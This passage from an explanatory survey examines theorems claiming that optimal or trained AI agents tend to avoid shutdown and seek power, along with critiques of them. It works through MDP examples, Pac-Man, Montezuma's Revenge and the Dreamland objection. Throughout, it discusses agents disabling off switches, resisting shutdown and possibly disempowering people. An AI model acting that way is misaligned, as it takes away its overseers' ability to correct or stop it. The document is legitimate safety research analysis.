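| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A policy that alternates between two states forever has a recurrent state distribution that puts probability 1/2 on each. So does a policy that leads to one of two terminal states with equal probability. In both cases, the average reward is the sum of the two states' rewards, each multiplied by its state's probability.

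The running example has six recurrent state distributions from the start state, each with all its weight on a single terminal state. The hub has no weight in any of them, which removes the obstacle to comparing *right* with *off*. Swapping the off state with R1 turns the only distribution on the *off* side into one of the three on the right.

Theorem 6.13 states the general result. Let D and D′ be two sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can reach from the same state. The theorem has two conditions:

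- D contains a copy of D′.
- The non-dominated recurrent state distributions outside D and D′ have no states in common with those inside.

For most reward distributions, a policy that maximises average reward is then at least as likely to end up in D as in D′. If D also has a non-dominated member outside the copy, the converse fails. Like the restriction on third actions in Proposition 6.9, the second condition keeps the swap from changing the value of anything else. Proposition 6.12 is the equivalent for POWER at γ = 1, and requires only that the recurrent state distributions from one state contain a copy of the non-dominated ones from the other.

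In the running example, D contains the distributions for R1, R2 and R3, and D′ contains only the distribution for the off state. Both conditions hold, and R2 and R3 are outside the copy, so the converse fails too. The orbit that narrowly favored *off* now favors *right* by 84 to 3, with 165 ties.

The average-reward result does not settle what happens when the discount rate γ is slightly below 1. The 66-to-65 result holds however close γ is to 1, because that orbit has many equal rewards and the hubs then break ties that average reward leaves unbroken. Turner and colleagues leave the connection between average reward and discount rates near 1 to future work.

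Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to single states. If the agent can reach either of two states with certainty and stay there forever, then for most reward distributions, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the first state. If there is a third such state, the converse fails. With independent rewards in the running example, ending up somewhere other than the off state is optimal with probability 5/6.

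But the probability of ending up somewhere other than R1 is also 5/6. The corollary applies equally to every state in which the agent can stay, including shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the center of a room. For most goals, staying there forever is not optimal, but the robot may still pass through that spot or pause there. With shutdown, the agent cannot leave once it enters, so a tendency to end up elsewhere is a tendency to avoid shutdown altogether.

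Average reward also doesn't account for the effort of avoiding shutdown. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* quotes an earlier version of the paper on an agent that will end up in shutdown unless it acts to prevent this. If the agent is infinitely farsighted, most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown however complex the preventive action is. An agent that needed 1,000 steps to disable its off switch would lose no average reward. But at γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so many goals would favor collecting a reward sooner.

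### Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as their larger example. They keep the rules for how the player and ghosts move, but let any reward function over the game's states replace the usual score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" terminal state that shows the board's final configuration.

In the example, the player dies immediately by going left, while the other directions lead to thousands of recurrent state distributions that going left cannot reach. Corollary 6.14 therefore implies that, for most reward functions, a player who maximises average reward does not go left, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score. Dying immediately is optimal for some reward functions, namely those that give a high reward to that exact final board.

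The corollary guarantees only that at least half of each orbit favors avoiding that death or is indifferent. Independent rewards suggest a much larger share. If the game had exactly 1,000 possible endings, each a different terminal state, and their rewards were independent draws from one continuous distribution, the death on the left would be the best ending with probability 1/1,000. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* makes a similar point about symmetries. If the larger set of options contains the smaller one twice over, the agent is at least twice as likely to favor the larger set. Turner and colleagues ask whether, under their theorem, a million different swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than a single one, but they don't answer this in the paper.

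Many environments probably have the necessary symmetries, because space is regular. If a robot can move freely between three similar rooms, its recurrent state distributions fall into three similar groups, one for each room. Swapping two rooms swaps their groups.

### Routes, detours and resources

Theorem 6.13 describes where optimal policies tend to end up, but not which first action they take to get there. If two actions lead to overlapping sets of destinations, the destinations don't determine the choice between them. In the three rooms, the first entrance gives the agent more POWER for most bounded reward distributions at γ = 1, but is optimal less often under independent uniform rewards. Turner and colleagues explain that POWER depends on the mean of the optimal value, while optimality probability is more like a comparison of medians. The two can differ because an entrance can make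 a large difference to a few goals and be a small detour for the rest.

This problem does not arise at a fork where two actions lead to separate sets of recurrent state distributions, with no way to cross between them, and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set then tends both to have the highest average reward and to seek more POWER. The running example has such a fork, and Turner and colleagues think they are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

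The step from keeping options open to taking things from others is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues suggest that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. Their model has one decision-maker and treats any other people or machines as part of the transition probabilities. The agent's gains may or may not leave fewer resources for others. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

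"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" argues that deactivating a misbehaving agent might not work, because an agent that maximizes average reward would generally prevent deactivation if it physically could. Whether it could depends on the environment. If no available action prevents deactivation, all of the agent's options lead to shutdown, and there is no larger set of options for most reward functions to favour.

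### From MDPs to sets of lotteries

The argument about partners uses very little of the MDP. The value of a policy is a sum of rewards multiplied by the entries of a visit distribution, and any list of numbers could take the visit distribution's place. In particular, it could be a lottery, which gives the probability of each of a finite number of outcomes. If u assigns a utility to each outcome, the expected utility of a lottery x is

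x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + xₙuₙ

This has the same form as the value of a policy, so Turner and colleagues first prove their central lemma on optimality for finite sets of vectors, then apply it to visit distributions.

The lemma concerns a finite menu C of lotteries and two sets, A and B, drawn from it. Suppose an involution of the outcomes turns every lottery in A into a lottery in B. The surplus is the set of lotteries in B that are not images of lotteries in A. If the same involution maps the menu minus the surplus onto itself, then for most utility functions B is at least as likely as A to contain an optimal lottery. Before applying the lemma, one can remove from A all lotteries that are never its only best member, and from C lotteries that are never the only best choice on the menu.

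For a perfectly patient agent in the running example, the menu has six lotteries, each of which makes one terminal state certain. A contains the lottery for the off state, and B contains the lotteries for R1, R2 and R3. Swapping the off state with R1 leaves R2 and R3 as the surplus. The swap maps the rest of the menu, which is the set of lotteries for the off state, R1, L1 and L2, onto itself.

The condition on the rest of the menu is easy to overlook, and the conclusion can fail without it. Suppose that there are three outcomes, x, y and z, and that the agent can choose x for certain, y for certain, or a coin flip between x and z. Exchanging x with y turns the first option into the second and vice versa, so one might expect them to be optimal equally often. Now give the outcomes utilities of 0, 6 and 10 in each of the six possible orders:

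| Utility of x | Utility of y | Utility of z | Expected utility of the coin flip | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 | x |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 8 | x |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 3 | y |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 3 | y |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 8 | coin flip |
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 5 | y |

Choosing y for certain is best in three cases, while choosing x for certain is best in only two. Swapping x and y would turn the coin flip between x and z into one between y and z, which is not on the menu. When x and z are both good, the coin flip can be better than choosing x for certain, which leaves x with one fewer case, and no option on the menu does the same to y.

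Randomness can also leave the right side without a copy of the left side's options. Suppose each move out of the right hub succeeds with probability 0.99, and otherwise takes the agent to one of the other two terminal states on that side with equal probability. Each option on the right then has probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, while the options on the left remain certain. No permutation turns a certain outcome into a lottery with three possible outcomes, so the lemma no longer applies to the comparison between *right* and *left*, although the agent's situation has barely changed. Turner and colleagues name irregular randomness as a limit of their results and hope that later work will cover sets that are almost similar.

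The lemma starts from a finite menu, regardless of how that menu was produced. An MDP in which the agent may follow any policy produces one menu of visit distributions. A rule that forbids some of these policies produces a smaller menu, and the lemma applies to it if the remaining options still meet the two conditions.

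## Agents that are trained or only partly rational

The theorems so far assume an agent that always picks a best option. People don't do this, and neither do programs that learn by trial and error in a large environment. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that many agents that make mistakes or settle for any acceptable option still tend to keep their options open. Like the earlier proofs, theirs pairs up goals by swapping rewards, but it doesn't require the agent to choose well.

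### Retargetable choice

Turner and Tadepalli describe any way of choosing as a function f that depends on a parameter θ. The parameter is often a reward function, but it can be anything with entries to permute. For a set of outcomes X, f(X | θ) is the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in X. The way of choosing is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ satisfies the following for every θ:

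if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ)

In words, whenever the agent is more likely to choose from A, permuting its parameter by φ makes it more likely to choose from B. By the same pairing as before, every orbit contains at least as many parameters that favor B as parameters that favor A. The permutation φ doesn't have to be its own inverse, because the definition assumes that φ reverses the agent's preference.

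The main theorem uses n permutations instead of one and has three conditions:

- Each permutation turns every parameter that favors A into one that favors B.
- The permuted parameters still belong to the set of parameters under consideration.
- Different permutations never turn parameters that favor A into the same result.

Every orbit then contains at least n times as many parameters that favor B as favor A. Excluding ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the parameters in each orbit favor B.

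For a perfectly patient agent in the running example, let A contain only the off state and B contain R1, R2 and R3. Three useful swaps each exchange the reward of the off state with that of one R state. If a reward function favors the off state over all three R states, each swap moves the winning reward to a different R state, so the three resulting reward functions are distinct. At least three times as many reward functions therefore favor the right side as favor the off state. If B contains all five of the other terminal states, there are five such swaps and the guaranteed share is 5/6. This answers a question Turner and colleagues had left open, which was whether more swaps guarantee a stronger tendency.

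However, the theorem guarantees only whole-number multiples. In an orbit with nine different rewards, a patient agent prefers the right side for three reward functions for every two where it prefers the left. Since that ratio is less than two to one, the theorem guarantees only that the agent prefers the right side at least as often as the left.

### Which ways of choosing qualify

Suppose that the six terminal states have rewards 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 in some order. There are 120 possible orders. A patient agent might choose among the states in any of these ways:

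- **Optimal choice:** it takes the state with reward 3.
- **Satisficing:** it picks at random among the states whose reward meets a threshold, here 2.
- **Softmax choice:** it picks each state with a probability proportional to e^(reward/T), where T is a "temperature", here 1. Better states are more likely, but no state is ruled out.
- **Uniformly random choice:** it picks each of the six states with probability 1/6.
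- **Stubborn choice:** it always picks the off state.

A count outside the paper shows how many of the 120 orders make the agent more likely to end up on the right side than in the off state, and how many do the opposite:

| Way of choosing | Right side more likely | Off state more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Satisficing | 72 | 16 | 32 |
| Softmax | 92 | 28 | 0 |
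| Uniformly random | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Stubborn | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Every agent except the stubborn one meets the guaranteed ratio of three to one. Turner and Tadepalli prove this guarantee for every decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. As before, B must contain n copies of A, and the swaps must leave the whole menu unchanged.

Softmax choice shows why it works. Suppose the off state has reward 3, R1 has 2 and R2 has 1. The agent then ends up in the off state with probability 0.61 and on the right side with probability 0.33. If the off state and R1 exchange rewards, they also exchange probabilities, because a softmax agent takes no notice of which state a reward belongs to. That gives a new chain:

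right side after ≥ R1 after = off before > right side before ≥ R1 before = off after

The numbers are 0.72 ≥ 0.61 = 0.61 > 0.33 ≥ 0.22 = 0.22. The chain doesn't require better states to be more likely. An agent that always picks the worst state also qualifies, since minimizing a reward function is the same as maximizing its negative. An agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best qualifies too. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of some base distribution, qualify if the base distribution is uniform.

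Uniformly random choice qualifies trivially, because it never favors the off state and so there is nothing to reverse. But the agent has to choose its *destination* at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing actions at random to turning a steering wheel at random. If the agent in the running example picks random actions, it switches off with probability 1/3 and goes right with probability 1/3, whatever its reward function. If a second action at the start also switched it off, it would favor the off state under every reward function.

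The stubborn agent fails because it acts the same way whatever its reward. An agent that copies a person who always switches the machine off would fail for the same reason. More generally, the tendency can disappear when the agent's decision rule treats shutdown differently from other outcomes with the same expected utility.

The theorem also doesn't account for margins, so a reward function that makes survival 51 percent likely counts as much as one that makes it certain. Ties can also be common. In Turner and Tadepalli's simplified version of Pac-Man, the three endings (death, a cherry and an apple) have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 is more likely to survive than to die under two of the six orders, and equally likely to do either under the other four.

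### Montezuma's Revenge

For a learning agent, the function f includes the whole training process. It takes a reward function, trains a policy, and gives the probability that the policy leads to some outcome. No one can compute this probability for a modern learning system, but it may be possible to argue without computing it that the training process is retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli try this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player crosses a temple full of traps and collects items. The game is hard for learning programs because rewards are rare. They start with the first move, which has five possible actions. Suppose the reward depends only on that move and the agent picks the most rewarding action. Then at least four times as many reward functions favor one of the other four actions as favor *down*. The same ratio holds for a simple learner that tries out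 the actions and then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward.

However, the result depends on whether retargeting changes the agent's rewards for moves or for final outcomes. Suppose that every first move except *down* kills the player. An agent with rewards for moves will die under most reward functions, because four of the five moves are fatal. An agent with rewards for final outcomes will go down and survive under most reward functions, because most outcomes require it to be alive.

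Turner and Tadepalli next give the agent a reward for whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the agent leaves the first room than if it stays, because it can collect more items, score more points and reach more places. For an agent that always reaches the best screen, the number n in the theorem is at least the ratio of the larger count of screens to the smaller, rounded down.

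A trained agent may never find the best screen. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, fails to leave the first room. Rewards elsewhere in the temple therefore never affect what it learns, and no permutation of them can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli then suppose an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, with a reward at the end for each item the agent holds. The agent can get only a key in the first room, but it can also get a sword if it explores, with or without the key. They reason that if training produces an agent that stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would produce an agent that leaves to get the sword.

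This is a semi-formal argument about training, not an experiment. It assumes that the algorithm explores enough to find the sword and reliably learns to fetch it when the sword is worth more. The argument applies only to imperfect training. An optimal agent would leave under both sets of values, because a sword and a key are worth more than a key alone.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will usually be more retargetable, because a good training method can teach many different tasks. On this view, the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 could not learn the sequence of actions needed to resist shutdown, which is why they did not resist it.

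### Goals that fit the training

A trained agent often has to act in situations that never came up in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the retargeting theorem to this case. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they treat for simplicity as a reward function. This reward function may differ from the one its trainers used.

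The training-compatible goal set is the set of all reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behavior fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

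Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead elsewhere. They make these assumptions:

- The agent is equally likely to have learned any goal in the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training.
- The discount rate is high.

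To see how the proof works, suppose that the start of the running example is the new state and that none of the nine states occurred in training. Krakovna and Kramar's model differs from the running example only in that the agent collects the shutdown state's reward a single time. It can still collect the rewards of the other five terminal states forever. At γ = 0.9, switching off is worth 0.9 times the shutdown state's reward, while heading for R1 is worth at least 8.1 times R1's reward.

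If the agent prefers to switch off, the off state's reward must therefore be much higher than R1's. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent can collect the high reward forever at R1, so switching off is no longer optimal. The same is true of swaps with L1, L2, R2 and R3. According to Krakovna and Kramar, the new reward function still fits the training, because the swap changes rewards only in states that the agent never visited. This gives five permutations, so, ties aside, at least 5/6 of the goals in each orbit make the agent avoid shutdown. Since all goals are equally likely, the agent probably avoids it. In the running example, the argument works at any discount rate above 1/2, where the discounted number of visits to each of the five states, γ/(1 − γ), is greater than 1.

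The result depends heavily on the rule that the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. Under this rule, with γ = 0.9, an agent switches off only if the off state's reward is at least nine times that of every other terminal state. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this happens less than once in 350,000 draws. If the off state instead gives its reward at every step, as it does elsewhere in the running example, the agent switches off about one time in five. The swaps can then also fail to change the agent's choice. With a reward of 0.95 for the off state, 1 for R1 and 0 elsewhere, the agent switches off both before and after the two rewards are swapped, because R1 takes a step longer to reach.

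The claim that the new goal still fits the training also seems to have a gap. Suppose that in training the agent stayed in a room with reward 1 per step, although it could have left through a door to the start state. The off state has reward 5 and the other eight states have reward 0. At γ = 0.9, staying in the room is worth 10 and going through the door to switch off is worth 5.05, so the agent's behavior was optimal for the original goal. If the rewards of R1 and the off state are swapped, going through the door becomes worth 37.45. An agent with the new goal would have left the room, so the new goal does not fit the training.

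Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent cannot get from the new states back to the training states. The example shows that the proof must also rule out movement in the other direction, for instance by assuming that the agent could not have reached the new states during training. This assumption holds in CoinRun, where the player cannot walk from one level into a different version of it. Where it does not hold, an agent's failure to pursue an outcome it could have pursued is evidence about its goal.

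### From counting goals to predicting behavior

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Krakovna and Kramar still idealize the agent. Instead of assuming an optimal policy, they assume that the agent has a training-compatible goal, meaning one that fits its training perfectly, and that all such goals are equally likely.

The assumption of equal likelihood has drawn the most criticism. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, illustrates the criticism with a person who finds someone's pet albino snake unattended. The person has never faced this situation, but has learned not to steal and so walks away. If all goals that fit the person's past were equally likely, the chance of walking away would be at most one half, and it would shrink with each additional thing the person could do with the snake. Thorstad argues that AI systems also learn general features of situations, such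 as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. A system might similarly learn that it should honor requests to shut down.

In an orbit with nine different rewards, one goal in six makes a patient agent switch off. If training were 20 times as likely to produce each of these goals as each of the others, the agent would switch off with probability 20/25, or 0.8. The prediction based on the theorem would then be wrong, even though the theorem would still be true.

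Krakovna and Kramar list equal likelihood among their simplifying assumptions and call for work on how likely it is to hold. Thorstad's objection doesn't show that training usually produces the right goal, and in CoinRun it did not. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal if training approximately maximizes average reward, but not if training minimizes the worst expected shortfall from the best achievable reward. In randomly generated grid worlds, a standard training method produced agents with the wrong goal. Methods based on the shortfall were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that minimizes it. The possible goals were the same for every method, so the difference in results came from how the agents were trained, which a count of goals does not include.

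Turner no longer accepts counting arguments as a basis for prediction. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) describes both of his papers on power-seeking as "irrelevant counting arguments" and says that he spent thousands of misdirected hours proving such theorems. One reason he gives is that reward in modern reinforcement learning controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and this does not ensure that the resulting system tries to get reward. Turner and Tadepalli had already made a similar point in a footnote.

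His other reason applies even to systems that do have goals. He quotes Belrose and Pope on a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers. Almost none of the functions that give the right answers on the training problems do well on new ones. Counting functions would therefore lead one to expect the network to fail on new problems, but such networks succeed. According to Turner, what matters is something closer to how much of the space of network parameters leads to each kind of behavior, and no one knows how to calculate this for future systems.

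The essay mainly argues against the claim that AI systems will secretly scheme against their developers even if no one trains them to pursue goals. It explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. Its argument about counting applies to those systems too, but it only removes a reason to expect them to avoid shutdown, without giving a reason to expect them to accept it.

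*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) trains agents in a grid world where they get a reward for reaching a goal tile and may receive a shutdown signal on the way. When trained by methods other than the paper's own, agents accepted shutdown less than 10 percent of the time, even when accepting it brought a large reward. The best policy in that case was to keep stepping back onto the shutdown tile until the signal came, but the agents went on to the goal.

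These agents avoided shutdown because they failed to maximize reward, which is the reverse of what the theorems on optimal policies describe. In an early phase of training, the agents took only actions that reject shutdown, and this may be why they kept rejecting it later. Still, the result shows that a learned policy can avoid shutdown even when its reward function favors accepting it.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way this could happen. Suppose a person wants an agent to shut down, and the agent learns its reward from that person's judgments. Steps toward shutdown are useful to the person, so the agent may mistakenly learn that they are rewarding in themselves. It could then stay on to keep taking them. This argument does not depend on counting goals, and the person's true goal is one of the few that favor shutdown.

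Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, take a more practical approach and ask whether an agent that shuts down in tests will also shut down in a slightly different environment. For near-optimal policies, they prove that small changes in the MDP will not make the agent take longer to shut down, given a suitable measure of how similar two MDPs are. They prove a related result for policies that satisfy certain constraints, which hold for various models, including language models. But they find natural cases in which an arbitrarily small change can produce a policy that never shuts down.

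## What the theorems predict about a particular agent

The theorems count goals, but a machine has one goal, or one set of goals, and acts on that. Suppose someone is about to switch on a capable machine and wants to know whether it will resist shutdown and take power from people. To get the answer yes from the theorems, this person has to assume all of the following:

- The model has the right states, and the machine's options if it stays on include a copy of its options if it shuts down.
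- At least half of the goals in each orbit, ties aside, therefore favor staying on.
- The machine is as likely to have one goal in an orbit as any other.
- It chooses well enough to act on its goal.
- Staying on and keeping its options open will lead it to take power from people.

Turner and Tadepalli's results on retargetable agents support the assumption about choosing well. The debate is mostly about the rest.

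### What holds at which discount rate

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorems but disputes what follows from them. His summary of the theorems needs a correction. He uses an environment from Turner and colleagues in which the agent can shut down, enter a left room or enter a right room. Each room has an entry state, which the agent passes through once, and two further states. The agent can wait in either of the further states in the right room, but in only one of them in the left room. According to Thorstad, most reward functions rank going right at least as high as going left, and going left at least as high as shutting down, at any discount rate.

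The comparison between right and left follows from Proposition 6.9. The comparison between left and shutdown does not, because the agent passes through an entry state on the left and no such state on its way to shutdown. A check outside both papers shows that the claim is also false. Take the eight reward functions that give 0 to one state and 1 to the other seven:

- If the 0 is on the left entry state, or on the left state where the agent can wait, only shutting down avoids it. Shutting down is then optimal and going left is not.
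- If the 0 is on the shutdown state, going left is optimal and shutting down is not.
- In the other five cases, both are optimal.

Shutdown therefore wins by two to one at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. The corresponding claim about POWER holds at every discount rate, but Turner and colleagues' general results on optimal policies and shutdown are about agents that maximize average reward. Thorstad says he left this part out because it would make his paper much more mathematically demanding.

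The slip doesn't weaken his objections, because it overstates what the theorems prove. But it matters to anyone using the theorems to make predictions, because the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that discounts future reward at all. The tendency can still exist without the guarantee. In the running example with uniform rewards, there is a weak tendency at γ = 0.5.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking power

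Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The third is that agents are likely to pursue them so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe by seeking power requires the third claim.

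A theorem about avoiding shutdown helps to answer people who say that a machine trying to take over could be switched off. Whether a machine would try to take over is a separate question, and Thorstad calls the move from one to the other "premise shifting". Turner and colleagues connect the two only through their conjecture that very patient agents tend to gather resources at others' expense.

Thorstad considers two defenses of the conjecture. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open might gather all the resources it can, partly to stop people from using them to close its options. He replies, following Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, that disempowering people can also close options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent may also value its options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe to keep them. The second defense is that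 agents that seek POWER seek power in the ordinary sense. But POWER is an ability to achieve goals, and an agent can want that ability in order to drink green tea or save the whales.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, illustrates the difference between POWER and power over others with a group of friends ordering pizza. The friends are so deferential that if any of them suggested a different topping, the rest would agree. Each of them can bring about any outcome, and none has less power because the others have it. Tarsney adds that this changes when agents want different things and do not defer to each other. Power then depends at least partly on who can stop whom, and an agent that seeks more of it has some reason to reduce other people's share.

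An off switch belongs to this second kind of case. Whoever holds a working switch has power over the machine, and a machine that disables the switch takes that power away. So Thorstad is right that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, but the two are somewhat related. We still lack a reason to think that the machine would take more power from people than it needs to stay on, or that staying on would require taking very much.

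### Is the agent's goal a typical one?

Thorstad's objection to permuted goals is similar to his objection to the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that an agent acts on the values it has. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady cross the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the permutations of these values rank a crime highest, but that does not make him likely to commit one.

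Permuted values would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with them, for example if its designers had trained it a little differently. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural reading of the argument, but he points out that the model includes no learning or training, so it can't show which goals an agent could easily have had.

Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They acknowledge that the members of an orbit need not be equally likely. They also say that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor seeking power under the theorems' conditions, but they add that there is other information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. This leaves the more modest claim that it may be hard to specify a goal that doesn't favor a harmful kind of power-seeking.

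In an earlier working paper, Thorstad replies that this difficulty has to be argued for. That seems correct, but the theorems still have a limited use. If goals that favor shutdown are a minority, designers can't expect to get one by chance. How reliably they can produce one deliberately depends on how they train the agent. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to the idea of convergent power-seeking, also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random. But he points out that the probability of power-seeking need not be high to matter, and that an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about".

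Thorstad has some evidence that designers can aim well. He asked GPT-4o, which he concedes is far from the best language model, what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies and rejected his suggestion of giving every living person tumors to speed up research. This is evidence that the model understands why the plan would be wrong, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it could carry it out. Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation in the working paper. But he mostly addresses understanding when he argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

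Another objection in the working paper is that theorems like these treat agents as wise enough to overpower humanity yet simple enough to describe with reinforcement learning, which most psychologists consider an incomplete account of human thought. This seems less damaging to Turner and colleagues' results, because an optimal policy for an MDP can come from trial and error, careful planning or any other kind of thinking.

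### Dreamland

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large closed network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By Proposition 6.9, most reward functions then rank entering Dreamland at least as high as entering either room. In this case Thorstad is right that the result holds at every discount rate, because the agent passes through an entry state in Dreamland just as it does in a room.

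The effect can be large. If a Dreamland of ten states replaces the off state in the running example, and the agent can wait in any of them, a perfectly patient agent has fifteen possible final states. With independent rewards, each is equally likely to be the best. Ten of them are in Dreamland, so the agent enters Dreamland with probability 2/3. If Dreamland has 100 states, the probability is 100/105, or about 95 percent.

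Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If they accept that agents would tend to enter Dreamland, then teaching AI systems about Dreamland is an easy remedy for the danger. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly, they are no longer arguing from the number of states, so they can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

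The second answer is more plausible. If goals never distinguish between the ten states of Dreamland, so that all ten always have the same reward, Dreamland counts as one final state among six, and a patient agent enters it with probability 1/6. But the same reasoning applies elsewhere. If goals also never distinguished between R1, R2 and R3, or between L1 and L2, each side would count as one state too, and the agent would be equally likely to take any of the three first actions. The original result therefore depends on the assumption that goals distinguish between the states on the right.

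A defender can reasonably make that assumption. A machine that stays on can bring about many different futures, and goals tend to be about the differences between those futures, not about whether the machine counts sheep or goats after it has withdrawn from the world. But this is information about which goals are likely, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed to require so little of it.

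### Who decides what counts as a state?

Dreamland raises a question that people had already asked about the theorems: does the answer depend on how the modeler divides the world into states? Turner, writing under his online name TurnTrout, argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that it does not. Suppose someone claims that being caught by the red ghost in Pac-Man is really five googolplex different states. If that were true, Turner agrees, optimal policies would tend to get caught immediately, but he calls the claim "both falsifiable and false". The agent's design fixes how it encodes its observations and actions, and those encodings, together with the rules of the game, determine the MDP. An observer may be uncertain about the encodings but cannot choose them freely.

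The opposing view is that this only moves the choice earlier, because someone has to choose the encodings. A Pac-Man agent could use just three states: the start, being caught and surviving. Being caught and surviving would then offer the same number of options.

An encoding can also include too much history. Suppose the agent in the running example has three buttons and presses one at every step, and the state includes a record of all the presses so far. Once the machine is off, the buttons do nothing, but the record continues. After ten presses there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible records, and each of the three first presses leads to 19,683 of them. If every record has its own independent reward, all three first presses are equally likely to be optimal, including the one that switches the machine off. But adding the record doesn't let the machine do anything more in the world after shutdown.

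A good defense is that no real machine keeps a complete record of the choices it makes after its own destruction, and hardly anyone wants a machine whose goal depends on which buttons it pressed when they did nothing. If rewards ignore the record, the original counts hold again. But this defense again rules out most of the reward functions that the encoding allows.

Turner seems to be right about any particular reinforcement learning system whose encodings are known. Forecasts about future systems are harder because they require some view of which encodings people will choose and which goals are likely under each. In a trained system, the encoding determines what the system can distinguish, but a goal it learns in training may depend on only a few of those distinctions.

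### How strong a bias random desires produce

Gallow starts from the assumption most favorable to the prediction, namely that the agent's desires really are random, and asks what follows. His model has a finite list of "worlds", meaning ways that everything might turn out. A desire function assigns each world a number. Desires are "sampled randomly" if three things are true of the probabilities an observer assigns to these numbers:

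- Every world has the same expected number.
- Each number is as likely to be above that expected value by any given amount as to be below it by the same amount.
- Learning the numbers for some worlds reveals nothing about the others.

The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility, with these numbers as the utilities.

Gallow also assumes that no world can result from two different actions. He calls decisions that meet this condition "grand world" decisions and argues that real decisions are like this, because an agent may care about how an outcome came about. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculation to turn humanity's atoms into something else. The assumption resembles the record of button presses, since one can always tell from the final result what the agent did.

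Gallow proves that there is no bias in a single choice between two actions. Each action's expected utility is equally likely to be above or below the same average, so both actions are equally likely to have the higher expected utility. This is true however different the actions are, provided that their expected consequences differ.

With three or more actions, a bias appears toward those that leave less to chance. If an action leads to many possible worlds, its expected utility averages over many independent numbers, and such averages rarely stray far from the mean. An action with one certain result has a better chance of being exceptionally good, and also of being exceptionally bad. If the numbers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an action that leads to worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂, … has standard deviation

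σ · √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

Suppose that one action is certain to lead to one world, a second is equally likely to lead to either of two worlds, and a third is equally likely to lead to any of four. Their expected utilities have standard deviations of σ, 0.71σ and 0.5σ. The agent takes the first action with probability 38 percent, the second with 33 percent and the third with 29 percent. Gallow gives the same percentages for a different example. Without any bias, each would be 33 percent, so knowing how uncertain the actions are helps an observer very little in predicting which one the agent will take.

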